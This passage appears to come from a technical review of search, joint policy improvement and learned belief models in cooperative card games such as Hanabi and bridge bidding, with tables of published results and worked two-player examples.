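| Players | Cards that the player to move can see | Upper limit on that player's range | Upper limit on a player's own possible hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| 3 | 10 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.8 million |
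| 4 | 12 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 390,625 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.3 × 10²² | 390,625 |

One-sided search does not have this problem, as the last column shows, because a single searcher needs a belief only about her own hand. That hand is smaller with four or five players than with two.

Retrospective updates also help less in larger teams, because each hint gives information about only one player's hand. Even if hints identified all of Bob's cards in a three-player game, Carol could still hold any of millions of hands, and the range for Alice's move would stay far above 10,000. Her moves would probably stay in the queue for much of the game, and the team would use one-sided search for most of it.

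Larger hands have the same effect. Sokota and colleagues say joint SPARTA cannot be used in the seven-card game, where even exact one-sided search ran out of memory.

They trace the difficulty to planning over public belief states in general. A planner that uses them has to spread its computation over every history that the public information allows, only one of which actually happened. This is manageable in Texas Hold'em poker because a player's two hidden cards can form only 1,326 combinations, which would always fit within a limit of 2,000.

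In games at the other extreme, the players learn nothing in common except how much time has passed, so a range that is too large when a player moves never shrinks afterwards. Under joint SPARTA's rules, the first searched move whose range exceeded the limit would stay in the queue until the game ended, and only the player who made it could search from then on.

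## What can players find only by changing their plans together?

Joint SPARTA keeps every player's beliefs correct, but each search changes only one move and assumes the partner will follow the blueprint afterwards. A two-by-two game illustrates this limitation. Alice and Bob each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 5 points if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Under the blueprint, both choose A.

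If Alice runs one-sided search, she finds that A earns 5 points with Bob's A and that B earns 0, so she keeps A. She does the same in joint SPARTA, because her rollouts still have Bob choosing A. Bob reruns her search, correctly concludes that she chose A, and chooses A too. Although their beliefs are accurate, they earn half of what they could.

Switching to B is a joint deviation. If Bob chooses B with probability *p*, Alice earns 10*p* from B and 5(1 − *p*) from A, so B is better for her than A only when *p* is above 1/3. If Bob is certain to choose A, B earns Alice nothing, however large the prize for both choosing B. The risk of switching alone is enough to keep the players in their convention. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the general point that a team can be stuck arbitrarily far below its best joint policy, even though its members have no conflict of interest.

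Hanabi conventions can trap a team in the same way. Suppose a certain hint means "discard" under the blueprint, but the team would score more if it meant "play your newest card". If only Alice adopts the new meaning, Bob discards when she wants him to play, and if only Bob adopts it, he plays when she wants him to discard. Bob sees the hint before he replies, but Alice's rollouts use the blueprint for his reply, so her estimates never include the benefit of the new meaning.

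### Counting two-move plans

Alice could look for joint deviations by comparing plans that cover both her move and Bob's reply. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, by Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, explains why this is impractical in Hanabi. Alice has about 20 moves, which lead to about 20 next situations. A plan has to specify one of Bob's roughly 20 replies for each situation, so there are about 20²⁰ plans, or 10²⁶.

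The paper also gives a formula for this number, which multiplies the number of each player's possible private histories by the number of that player's moves, then multiplies the results for all players. With two players, 20 moves and at most 9.8 million hands each, the formula gives at most about 4 × 10¹⁶. The larger figure, 20²⁰, comes from counting replies.

If no cards were hidden, the players could find the best reply to each of Alice's moves separately, checking only 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of moves instead of comparing whole plans. Hidden cards link these choices because Bob cannot see his own hand, so his best reply to a hint depends on all the hands for which Alice would give it. If she starts giving the hint for one more hand, its meaning changes for the others too. Even 20²⁰ is an undercount, because it ignores that each player's choice can depend on the cards that player sees.

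Fickinger and colleagues estimate that each move in Hanabi can lead to about 500 outcomes once newly drawn cards are counted, so three moves can lead to about 125 million.

### Fine-tuning the network during play

Fickinger and colleagues avoid listing plans by continuing to train the blueprint network during the game, on the current situation only. Their blueprint is a Q-network, which predicts the team's expected future score for each possible move. This fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, so training on one hand also affects its choices for similar hands.

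In the joint version, the search works as follows:

1. The program draws possible hands for both players from the public belief.
2. It simulates the next few moves from each draw, with both players using the network and sometimes trying random moves. At the end of this short horizon, it adds the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come.
3. It adjusts the network to predict these results better. It also mixes in games recorded during the original training, which keeps learning stable.
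4. It simulates 10,000 games with the new network and compares the average with the blueprint's. If the new network is ahead by at least 0.035 points, both players use it for the next moves. Otherwise they follow the blueprint for now and the program searches again on the next turn.

If *H* is the number of moves in the horizon, the training objective is to maximise

E[*r*₀ + … + *r*_(H−1) + maxₐ *Q*(*s*_H, *a*)],

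where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *Q*(*s*_H, *a*) is the blueprint's estimate for move *a* at the end of the horizon. Both players' moves within the horizon can change in the same training run, so a change in Alice's hint can come with a change in Bob's reply.

The search uses only public information, so one run covers every hand either player might hold, whereas joint SPARTA needs a separate run for each hand. Once the players adopt the new network, they can interpret a partner's move by running it once for each possible hand, as they would with the blueprint.

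Each player could run the search alone and get the same network if they agreed on the random numbers beforehand. In the experiments, Fickinger and colleagues ran it once and shared the result with both players to simplify the engineering. Separate runs would double the total computation, but the players could do them at the same time.

The one-sided version uses the searching player's own belief instead of the public belief and changes only that player's moves. It takes 5,000 training steps and searches three moves ahead, while the joint version takes 10,000 steps and searches two moves ahead, one for each player. The original blueprint took 2 million steps to train.

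### How much joint fine-tuning gains

Fickinger and colleagues tested two-player Hanabi in its standard form and with two hint tokens. Each entry shows the average score over 2,000 games with its standard error, followed by the share of perfect games.

| Method | Standard game | Two hint tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24.23 ± 0.04 (63.2%) | 22.99 ± 0.04 (17.5%) |
| One-sided SPARTA | 24.57 ± 0.03 (73.9%) | 23.60 ± 0.03 (25.9%) |
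| Joint SPARTA | 24.61 ± 0.02 (75.5%) | 23.67 ± 0.03 (26.9%) |
| One-sided fine-tuning | 24.59 ± 0.02 (75.1%) | 23.61 ± 0.03 (27.9%) |
| Joint fine-tuning | 24.62 ± 0.03 (75.9%) | 23.76 ± 0.04 (31.0%) |

Every search method clearly beats the blueprint in both games. In the standard game, the four search methods differ by at most 0.05 points, which is little more than one standard error of the difference, so the results do not show which is best.

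With two hint tokens, joint fine-tuning beats both one-sided methods by about 0.15 points, or three standard errors. The evidence that it beats joint SPARTA is weaker, with a lead of 0.09 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. The two joint methods differ more clearly in their share of perfect games, with a gap of 4.1 percentage points, or nearly three standard errors.

Looking further ahead does not seem to explain the gain. One-sided fine-tuning plans three moves ahead and one-sided SPARTA plans one, yet their scores differ by only 0.01 points with two hint tokens. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that searching for joint deviations helps. This is plausible, but some of the gain over joint SPARTA may come from searching on more turns. Joint SPARTA can let both players search only when the range is small enough, a limit that joint fine-tuning does not have.

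Fine-tuning is slow. One-sided SPARTA took 4 seconds per move with 5 processor cores and one graphics processor, while one-sided fine-tuning took 69 seconds per move to look one move ahead, with 20 cores and two graphics processors. Looking three moves ahead took 88 seconds, 28% longer. Joint fine-tuning took 180 seconds per move, which could add up to three hours in a 60-turn game.

Fine-tuning can also improve a weak policy quickly by concentrating on the current situation. In the single-player Atari game Ms. Pacman, Fickinger and colleagues started with a partly trained network that scored 1,880. Fine-tuning during play with 800,000 more samples raised the score to 5,510, while ordinary training with the same number of samples raised it to 1,920. But they warn that fine-tuning may stay close to a weak blueprint and miss very different policies.

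Later Hanabi programs have matched or passed joint fine-tuning without searching over two-move plans. In Sokota and colleagues' program, each player improves only the current decision. With both players searching, it averages 24.654 ± 0.007, and they report using two orders of magnitude less computation than the previous best method. Its lead of about 0.03 points over joint fine-tuning is one standard error, and it started from a stronger blueprint, so the two searches cannot be ranked from these scores. Fan and Farina's network scores 24.78 without search, about five standard errors above joint fine-tuning. Their training changes all the players' policies together, so a team can find better conventions before the game starts.

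### Splitting the value of a joint change

In small games, a team can calculate the exact value of a joint change instead of estimating it from simulations. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) gives a way to do this without evaluating the whole game again for every candidate plan.

Their method works with information sets. An information set is a group of complete situations that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must use the same policy in all of them. A change at one information set affects how often the players reach later ones, which makes it hard to add up the effects of several changes. For each situation *h* in an information set *I*, Tian and colleagues define the term

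ρ(*h*) = π′(*h*) · [Σₐ σ′(*I*, *a*) · *v*(*ha*) − *v*(*h*)].

Here π′(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the new joint policy, and σ′(*I*, *a*) is the probability that the new policy chooses move *a* there. The value *v*(*h*) is the expected final score from *h* if everyone follows the old policy, and *ha* is the situation after move *a*. The sum of these terms over all situations is exactly the new policy's value minus the old policy's.

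To see why, we can track, through a game played with the new policy, the expected final score if the players switched to the old policy from that point on. At the start, this expected score is the old policy's value. At the end, it is the actual score, which on average equals the new policy's value. In between, it changes on average only at moves where the two policies differ, so information sets with an unchanged policy contribute zero to the difference in value.

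In the two-by-two game, suppose both players switch from A to B:

- Alice's term is 0 − 5 = −5, because under the old policy Bob would meet her B with A.
- Bob's term is 10 − 0 = +10, because under the new policy Alice has always chosen B when he chooses.

The sum is the true gain, +5. Bob's term has to use the new policy's probabilities. With the old ones, it would measure his switch to B while Alice still chooses A, which is worth −5, and the total would wrongly be −10. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving games such as poker, calculates each player's terms using the old policy, so they do not add up to the value of a joint change.

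The formula reduces the computation needed to evaluate joint changes. For each situation, a program calculates *v*(*h*) and the old probability of reaching it only once. For each candidate, it then has to update only the probabilities at the information sets that change. With |*S*| situations and *M* candidates, the work is proportional to |*S*| + *M* instead of |*S*| × *M*. In one small bidding game, a round of search took about 20 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for evaluating every candidate from scratch.

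Joint Policy Search tries combinations of changes along a line of play, with one changed information set at each depth, and keeps the best. It can always choose to change nothing, so the team's value never falls, provided that the search has exact values for every situation. It may still miss the best joint policy, because an improvement may depend on changing several information sets at the same depth.

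### Results in small games

One of the test games is only about communication. Alice sees a number and sends Bob a series of binary signals, and the team earns 1 point if he guesses the number. Suppose there are four numbers and Alice sends two signals. The players have agreed on codes for 0 and 1, but Alice also sends the code for 0 when she sees 2 or 3. If only Alice changes and uses a new code for 2, Bob will not understand it. If only Bob changes and reads the new code as 2, nothing changes because Alice never sends it. If both change, the team's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

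Tian and colleagues first trained each team with counterfactual regret minimisation, then applied Joint Policy Search. The table compares the average scores with those of the Bayesian Action Decoder, which tracks public beliefs.

| Game | Regret minimisation | After Joint Policy Search | Bayesian Action Decoder | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, 7 signals | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
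| Miniature Hanabi | 9.11 | 9.50 | 9.47 | 10 |
| Bidding, 16 numbers | 10.47 | 10.56 | 9.81 | 10.75 |
| Miniature bridge, numbers 0 to 5 | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1.31 | 2.89 |

The scores in the first two columns are averages over 1,000 runs and those in the third are averages over 50, with standard errors of about 0.01. Joint Policy Search raised the average in all 11 games and versions that Tian and colleagues tested. At least one run reached the best known solution in each.

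In most of the games, the averages are still below the best known scores, so many runs stop at an inferior joint policy. The results also depend on the starting policies. In the largest version of miniature bridge, starting from the Bayesian Action Decoder's weak policies gave a score of 2.77, slightly better than the 2.74 in the table. Random starting policies did worse than those from regret minimisation, except in the communication game.

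Tian and colleagues also tried sampling only a few situations from each information set to reduce computation. In miniature Hanabi, the search reached the perfect score of 10 with one sample per set, compared with 9.50 when it used every situation. They explain that noise in the samples can help the search escape an inferior policy. The same noise can also make the policy worse, so the guarantee no longer holds. They ran 100 rounds and reported the best result.

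### Joint changes in bridge bidding

Bridge has four players in two partnerships. Before playing their cards, they bid in turn on how many tricks they can win, and each bid must be higher than the last. Partners may not discuss their 13-card hands, so they use their bids as a code. Each player sees only their own hand, and each of the other three could be any of about 8.1 billion hands. There are also about 10⁴⁷ possible bidding sequences, far too many to enumerate.

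Tian and colleagues therefore used Joint Policy Search to improve a neural network during training, with no search in the final games. In a small share of training games, the program paused partway through and tried combinations of a player's bid and the partner's next bid. It ran 25 simulations for each combination, assuming the opponents would keep to their current policy. The best combinations became training examples. The guarantee does not apply to this version because it relies on samples and includes opponents.

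They compared several ways to continue training the same starting network. Each resulting network played against ten independently trained networks. The margins are in international match points per deal, and computer bridge researchers consider a difference of 0.1 meaningful.

| Further training | Margin |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one player's bid, 1% of games | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
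| Joint search, 1% of games | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| Joint search, 5% of games | 0.66 ± 0.11 |
| Joint search, 10% of games | 0.39 ± 0.11 |

At the same 1% rate, the advantage of joint search over one-player search is within the noise. Joint search has a larger lead at 5%, but that is the best of three settings, and the lead nearly disappears at 10%. Tian and colleagues suggest that searching too often makes the network fit a few repeated examples too closely. The results lean towards joint search but are not conclusive.

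The final network beat WBridge5, a program that has won several computer world championships, by 0.63 ± 0.22 points per deal over 1,000 games. The previous best network had won by 0.41, but over only 64 games. The test covered only bidding, and a solver that sees all four hands replaced the card play. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this was somewhat unfair to WBridge5, whose bidding is designed for ordinary card play.

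Other programs have since passed this result. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) lists a margin of 0.85 for a program by Lockhart and colleagues and reports 1.24 for its own program. That program's network first learned from examples of a standard human bidding system, so its training began with a convention that already worked.

### Learning to leave a safe agreement

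Training can get stuck in the same way as search. Suppose both players in the two-by-two game usually choose A but try B 10% of the time. On average, Alice gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points from choosing A and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point from choosing B, so a training method that follows these averages will make her choose A more often.

Recent work tries to correct this with optimistic updates, which give more weight to good outcomes. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the idea with two players moving on a small grid. Meeting at one location earned the most, but a player there faced a penalty of 10 if the partner strayed. Meeting at a second location earned less but was safer. Ordinary learning tended to settle on the safer location, while optimistic updates helped the players reach the better one.

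*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, by Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, applies a similar idea to planning. Like JESP, the method improves one player's policy at a time, but it replaces the average reward with

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λ*X*)],

where *X* is the total reward and a larger λ gives more weight to high rewards. With λ = 1 and a partner who chooses B 10% of the time, A is worth 4.9 in the two-by-two game and B is worth 7.7. Alice therefore switches to B, and Bob follows when his turn comes.

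This works only if the partner sometimes chooses B. If Bob never chose B, the formula would still give it a value of zero. The method therefore changes each policy only partly at each step, which keeps other moves possible. A risk-seeking player may also overvalue a gamble that depends on luck instead of cooperation. The planner lowers λ during the calculation, so it ends by maximising the ordinary average. On several standard problems, it performed as well as the best existing planners, although its players had limited memory.

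In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) measure the joint part of a change directly. They prove that the difference in value between two policies is a finite sum, *J*⁽¹⁾ + *J*⁽²⁾ + …. The first term adds up the effects of changing each decision alone, and the second adds what comes from changing pairs of decisions together:

*J*⁽²⁾ = E[Σ (ρₛ − 1)(ρₜ − 1) · *A*ₜ], summed over all pairs of steps *s* < *t*.

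The average is over games played with the old policy. For each step, ρ is the new probability of the move made divided by its old probability, and *A*ₜ is how much better the later move is than the old policy's average.

Suppose that in the two-by-two game both players choose B 20% of the time, which earns 3.6 points on average. If only one of them raises this to 80%, the team loses 1.2 points. The two separate changes add up to a loss of 2.4, but the pair term is +5.4, so changing together gains 3 points. If each player raises the probability of B by *d*, the score changes by 15*d*² − 4*d*, which is a loss until *d* reaches about 0.27. A learner that raised both probabilities in small steps would therefore see the score fall before it rose.

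Liu and Xiong used the pair term to train a controller that decides which language model to call next and what earlier output it may read. The controller is one decision-maker choosing several times, not several players with different information, but its decisions depend on each other in the same way. For example, adding a model that analyses the text lowered accuracy on every benchmark when the controller made no other change, but calling it after a model that finds the relevant passage raised accuracy. Without the pair term, the controller never learned to use the analysing model.

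Removing the pair term lowered accuracy by 17.3 and 7.2 percentage points on two programming benchmarks, and by at most 1.4 points on the other three benchmarks. But pairs are not always enough. On a small test task with six linked decisions, the method gained 0.087 when it used only the first two terms to decide whether to accept a change, and 0.356 when it could also use an estimate that included every term. That estimate gets noisier as the number of decisions grows, so it needs more simulated games.

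## Can a learned belief model replace the exact one?

Computing exact beliefs requires listing every hand a player might hold, and with seven-card hands that list is too large for a computer's memory. A learned belief model is a neural network that takes a player's history and generates likely hands without listing them all. In two-player Hanabi, one-sided search with such a model keeps about 90% of the gain from exact beliefs and takes less than a quarter of the time. However, the model is accurate only in positions like those in its training games, and only while the partner follows the policy used in those games.

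### Predicting a hand card by card

Hu and colleagues named their method Learned Belief Search. Their network condenses Alice's action-observation history τ into a fixed-size summary, then predicts her cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest. Each prediction takes the earlier cards into account:

P(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ | τ) = P(*c*₁ | τ) · P(*c*₂ | τ, *c*₁) · … · P(*c*ₙ | τ, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁).

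Any distribution over hands factorises in this way, so errors come only from the network's estimates of the factors. Sampling a five-card hand takes five predictions of 25 probabilities each, whereas the exact list can have nearly 10 million entries. A sixth card adds one prediction but makes the list up to 25 times longer.

Conditioning each card on the earlier ones helps the network avoid drawing impossible hands. Suppose Alice can infer that exactly one of her first two cards is playable, and that either is equally likely. A method that stores a separate distribution for each card gives each a 50% chance, so half the hands it draws are impossible, with either two playable cards or none. The card-by-card network can give the first card a 50% chance and then give the second 0% or 100%, depending on whether the first is playable.

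Hu and colleagues trained the network on games in which both players followed the blueprint. The simulator knows the real hand, so training can adjust the network to minimise

−Σᵢ log P(*c*ᵢ | τ, *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁),

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are now the real cards. If a card turns out to be a red 1 in 70% of the games with a certain history, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the red 1 a probability of 0.7. The network therefore learns what Bob's moves imply without ever running his policy. Simulators kept producing new games throughout training, so the network could not simply memorise a fixed set.

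During play, Alice draws hands from the network and throws out any that contradict what she can see, such as one containing the red 5 when that card is already on the table. If too few legal hands remain, she follows the blueprint for that move. Otherwise she compares moves as in SPARTA, with the same threshold of 0.05 points for leaving the blueprint.

### Shorter rollouts and a shared memory

Learned Belief Search also stops each rollout after *N* moves and estimates the rest:

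final gain ≈ points scored in the next *N* moves + *Q*_Alice + *Q*_Bob.

The two *Q* values come from the blueprint. Its training method has each player's network output a share of the team's expected future score, and the shares add up to the total. Both hands are known in a simulated game, so the program can calculate both shares.

The other saving concerns the blueprint's memory, which SPARTA records separately for every possible hand. A newly drawn hand has no such record, so the program would have to replay the game from the first turn to build one. With 500 drawn hands at turn 40, that would take about 20,000 network evaluations before any rollout could start.

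Hu and colleagues avoided this by splitting the blueprint network in two. One part has a memory and receives only public information. The other has no memory and receives both the public information and the partner's current hand. The network multiplies the two parts' outputs to get the value of each move. Because the memory depends only on public information, all the drawn hands can share it.

The split loses no information in Hanabi, because any of Alice's cards that Bob saw earlier is either still in her hand or on the table, visible to everyone. In games where private and public information cannot be separated this way, the program would have to replay the game for each sample.

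### Scores and seconds per game

Hu and colleagues tested learned beliefs, with 16-move rollouts, on the same three hand sizes as exact beliefs. Both kinds of search ran on five CPU cores and one GPU.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint | Exact beliefs | Learned beliefs | Share of the exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 ± 0.01 | 24.52 ± 0.01 in 215 s | 24.48 ± 0.01 in 47 s | 91% |
| 6 | 24.57 ± 0.01 | 24.82 ± 0.01 in 1,747 s | 24.76 ± 0.01 in 42 s | 76% |
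| 7 | 23.67 ± 0.02 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 ± 0.01 in 58 s | Unknown |

The learned version scores 0.04 points lower than the exact one in the standard game and 0.06 lower with six cards. Both differences are small but probably real, at about three and four standard errors. The learned version's time per game barely changes with hand size, so its speed advantage over the exact version grows from 4.6-fold to 42-fold. With seven cards it scores 0.59 points higher than the blueprint, but nobody knows how much exact beliefs would have added.

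The number of moves in a rollout controls the trade-off between time and score. In the next table, the shares of the exact gain are averages over three blueprints, which are snapshots of one network after 1, 5 and 20 hours of training. The last column is for a larger network trained for 72 hours, with its share of the exact gain in brackets. The times are for the smaller network.

| Moves per rollout | Seconds per game | Speed-up over exact | Score, 20-hour blueprint | Average share of the exact gain | Score, 72-hour blueprint |
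|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, to the end | 215 | 1 | 24.52 | 100% | 24.66 (100%) |
| To the end | 121 | 1.8 | 24.42 | 81% | 24.59 (71%) |
| 32 | 84 | 2.6 | 24.45 | 87% | 24.60 (75%) |
| 16 | 47 | 4.6 | 24.48 | 91% | 24.62 (83%) |
| 8 | 25 | 8.6 | 24.43 | 86% | 24.59 (71%) |
| 4 | 14 | 15.4 | 24.41 | 79% | 24.55 (54%) |
| 2 | 9 | 23.9 | 24.35 | 67% | 24.44 (8%) |
| 1 | 6 | 35.8 | 24.26 | 55% | 24.43 (4%) |

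Hu and colleagues report that learned beliefs achieve between 55% of the benefit of exact search with 35.8 times less computation and 91% with 4.6 times less. The 55% figure does not hold for their strongest blueprint, where one-move rollouts gain 0.01 points, which is within the noise. A one-move rollout relies almost entirely on the blueprint's own value estimates, and a strong blueprint's choice of move probably already reflects most of that information. Rollouts of 16 moves still achieve 83% of the gain from exact search, and take 69 seconds per game instead of 364.

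With full-length rollouts, learned beliefs and the shared memory cut the time from 215 to 121 seconds. Stopping rollouts after 16 moves cuts another 74 seconds and raises the score.

### What the training costs

A learned belief model moves part of the computation from play to training. Hu and colleagues used 20 processor cores and two graphics processors to train the belief model, and 40 cores and three graphics processors for the blueprint.

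They also tested how to divide 24 hours of training between the blueprint and the belief model. The longer the blueprint trained, the better it played without search. But with search, the score was highest with about 18 hours for the blueprint and 6 for the belief model, and it fell when the belief model had less time.

Learned beliefs save 168 seconds per game in the standard version, so after about 130 games they have saved as much elapsed time as the six hours of training took. Training used more hardware than play, so it takes about 260 games to recover the graphics processor time and about 510 to recover the processor core time. With six-card hands, the same training would take 13 games to recover in elapsed time and about 50 in core time.

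These estimates are rough, partly because the belief models in the tables trained until they stopped improving, which may have taken more than six hours. Exact beliefs are the better choice for playing only a few games with a given blueprint, if they fit in memory. Over the 5,000 games used for each score, the learned model saves more than nine days of computing on one machine. Each new blueprint needs a new belief model, so researchers who are still changing the blueprint have to repeat the training.

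The belief network can take a smaller share of the training processor time in other games. For their Stratego program, Sokota and colleagues trained the playing networks on 16 graphics processors for a week and the belief network on four for four days, so the belief network used an eighth of the total processor time. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, much as Hu and colleagues' network predicts cards.

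### Where learned beliefs go wrong

Hu and colleagues measured belief quality by cross-entropy, the average training loss per card. A lower value means the model gives the real card a higher probability. If the logarithms are natural, a cross-entropy of 1.6 is equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely card types.

Over 1,000 games, the learned model did much better than a simple belief based only on the literal content of hints and the number of copies left. It still fell short of the exact belief, most of all late in the game, possibly in part because a fixed-size summary has to hold more history as the game goes on. Hu and colleagues suggest that transformers might narrow the gap.

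The model's beliefs are also less reliable in positions that the blueprint seldom reaches, because those positions were rare in the training games. Search leads to such positions when it finds moves that the blueprint undervalues.

This may explain why 16-move rollouts scored 0.06 points more than full-length rollouts with the 20-hour blueprint, a difference of about four standard errors. The blueprint tends to give low values to positions it rarely visited in training, so a search that relies on its estimates tends to avoid them. A full-length rollout uses the simulated final score instead, and is more likely to lead Alice into such a position.

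Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The belief model failed completely, forcing Alice to return to the blueprint, in 0.1% of games with full-length rollouts and 0.0083% of games with shortened rollouts.

Hu and colleagues propose retraining the belief model on games in which a player searches. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues instead used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They intended this to help the belief network in positions that arise against people, who play very differently from the program.

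A more serious problem arises when the partner also searches, because the model still treats every move as a blueprint move. More training on blueprint games cannot solve this.

### Retraining the belief model during play

Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, solve this problem by continuing to train the belief model during the game. Their method, belief fine-tuning, starts from a model trained in advance. At every turn, once the players have settled on the policy for that turn, the program does the following:

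1. It draws possible hands from the belief model for the previous turn.
2. It simulates the move for each hand, using the policy that the players are really following.
3. It records what everyone would see as a result.
4. It trains the model on these pairs of hands and observations, starting again from the original weights.

The program can then give the model the real observation and draw hands for the next search.

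The earlier example with hands X, Y and Z shows why this works. A model trained on blueprint games rules out Y after Bob's hint, because the blueprint gives that hint only for X and Z. If Bob's search chooses the hint whichever hand he sees, every simulated move in step 2 is that hint. The training pairs then combine the hint with X, Y and Z in the proportions 5 : 3 : 2, and the model learns that the hint gives no information about the hand.

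The policy affects the result only through the simulated moves, so the belief model doesn't need a description of the policy as an input. This matters for joint search, where the policy is a newly adjusted neural network, because at the time nobody had successfully trained a belief model that took such a network as input.

In step 1, errors in one turn's belief carry over into the training data for the next. The program could avoid this by simulating whole games from the start and keeping only those that match everything the players have seen. But if a simulated game had a one in five chance of matching at each move, only about one in 10 million would still match after ten moves.

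Sokota and colleagues measured the cross-entropy per card over 300 games. The first and last rows of the table are for beliefs about both hands based only on public information, while the middle row is for one player's belief about its own hand.

| Who searches | Rules and card counts only | Trained model | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| One player | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
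| Both players | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

All standard errors are about 0.01. Fine-tuning helps even when nobody searches and the games are just like those in training, probably because it concentrates a network of limited size on the current situation. It helps more when one player searches, which leads to unfamiliar positions, and most when both do, because moves then also have new meanings.

### What better beliefs add to joint search

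Sokota and colleagues then used these beliefs for joint search with Fickinger and colleagues' method, which retrains the players' policy during the game. The first two rows show average scores over 2,000 games, and the last row shows averages over 1,000.

| Game | Blueprint | Joint search, trained model only | Joint search, belief fine-tuning | Joint search, exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.23 ± 0.04 | 24.35 ± 0.03 | 24.58 ± 0.02 | 24.62 ± 0.03 |
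| Two hint tokens | 22.99 ± 0.04 | 23.35 ± 0.03 | 23.69 ± 0.03 | 23.76 ± 0.04 |
| Seven cards, four hint tokens | 23.67 ± 0.02 | 23.71 ± 0.07 | 24.18 ± 0.03 | Intractable |

Without fine-tuning, joint search with a learned belief model keeps 31% of the gain it gets with the exact one in the standard game, and 47% in the version with two hint tokens. With fine-tuning, it keeps about 90% in both. The remaining gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 points are within the noise.

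Sokota and colleagues attributed the low scores without fine-tuning to overestimated gains. They compared each search's estimated improvement over the blueprint. With the trained model alone, the search greatly overestimated its improvement throughout the game, so it adopted changes that gained little or nothing. With fine-tuning, its estimates were close to those from exact beliefs, apart from some overestimation near the end of the game.

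The seven-card results were the first success for joint search with approximate public beliefs in a game too large for exact ones, but joint search did not beat one-sided search. One-sided search with fine-tuned beliefs also scored 24.18, and with the trained model alone it scored 24.14 ± 0.04. Learned Belief Search, the simplest of these methods, had scored highest in the same seven-card game, with 24.26 ± 0.01 from a blueprint with the same average score. Its lead of 0.08 points over 24.18 is about 2.5 standard errors.

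Belief fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation. The main experiments used 10,000 training steps per decision, or 600,000 in a 60-turn game. Sokota and colleagues tested fewer steps in the easiest case, where nobody searches. Cross-entropy fell from 1.68 to 1.64 after 100 steps and to 1.61 after 1,000, and 10,000 steps gave no further improvement. A tenth of the computation may therefore be enough, although they caution that the model was already fairly good in this case.

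Fine-tuning during play can also replace some of the training beforehand. With fine-tuning, a model with half the usual training reached a cross-entropy of 1.63, compared with 1.68 for the fully trained model without fine-tuning. When the program fine-tuned the whole network, a model with a quarter of the usual units per layer reached 1.69.

Belief fine-tuning is practical when a search needs only the belief for the current position. Some algorithms, including the best-known ones for poker, estimate the value of many public beliefs during a single search. Sokota and colleagues think the method may be too slow for these algorithms, since each belief would need its own round of training.

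### When learning is provably efficient

Experiments in Hanabi cannot establish in general when a learned belief will be accurate. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025, first presented in December 2024) proves a guarantee for problems where observations are informative enough. As in Hu and colleagues' training, the learner can see the true state during training but not afterwards.

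Their condition is called γ-observability. Let *b* and *b*′ be two beliefs about the state, and let *Ob* and *Ob*′ be the probabilities of each observation under those beliefs. The condition requires

‖*Ob* − *Ob*′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖*b* − *b*′‖₁

for every pair of beliefs, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. In other words, different beliefs must lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation.

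In the tiger problem, a player certain that the tiger is on the left and one certain that it is on the right have beliefs that differ by 2. When they listen, the first expects a sound from the left with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.15, so their predictions differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. This gives γ = 1.4/2 = 0.7.

When γ is above zero, old observations gradually stop mattering, so a belief based on the last *L* steps is nearly as good as one based on the whole history. The required *L* grows roughly as log(*SH*/ε)/γ⁴, where *S* is the number of states, *H* the number of steps and ε the allowed error. The factor 1/γ⁴ is about 4 when γ = 0.7 and 10,000 when γ = 0.1.

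Cai and colleagues' algorithm explores the states, estimates the transition and observation probabilities, and computes beliefs from this estimated model. Some states are so hard to reach that the algorithm cannot collect enough data on them. It leaves these out and redirects their probability to other states, which preserves the observability condition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training games is at most proportional to

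(*S*²*AH*²*O* + *S*³*AH*²)/ε² + *S*⁴*A*²*H*⁶*O*/(εγ²),

where *A* and *O* are the numbers of actions and observations. The time is also polynomial in all these quantities.

This guarantee describes how the number of games needed grows, but it is of little use for predicting that number. For a problem the size of the tiger problem (two states, three actions, two observations) with ten steps, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6 billion games, although the belief is a single number that Bayes' theorem gives directly.

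Even with a learned belief, finding a good policy still takes quasipolynomial time, and earlier work showed that this cannot be improved in general. An error in the belief can lower the policy's expected reward by as much as *H*² times the error, ignoring a constant factor.

Hanabi does not satisfy the condition. Alice never sees her own cards, so her observations have the same probabilities for two hands that match the latest hint in the same positions. This makes γ zero.

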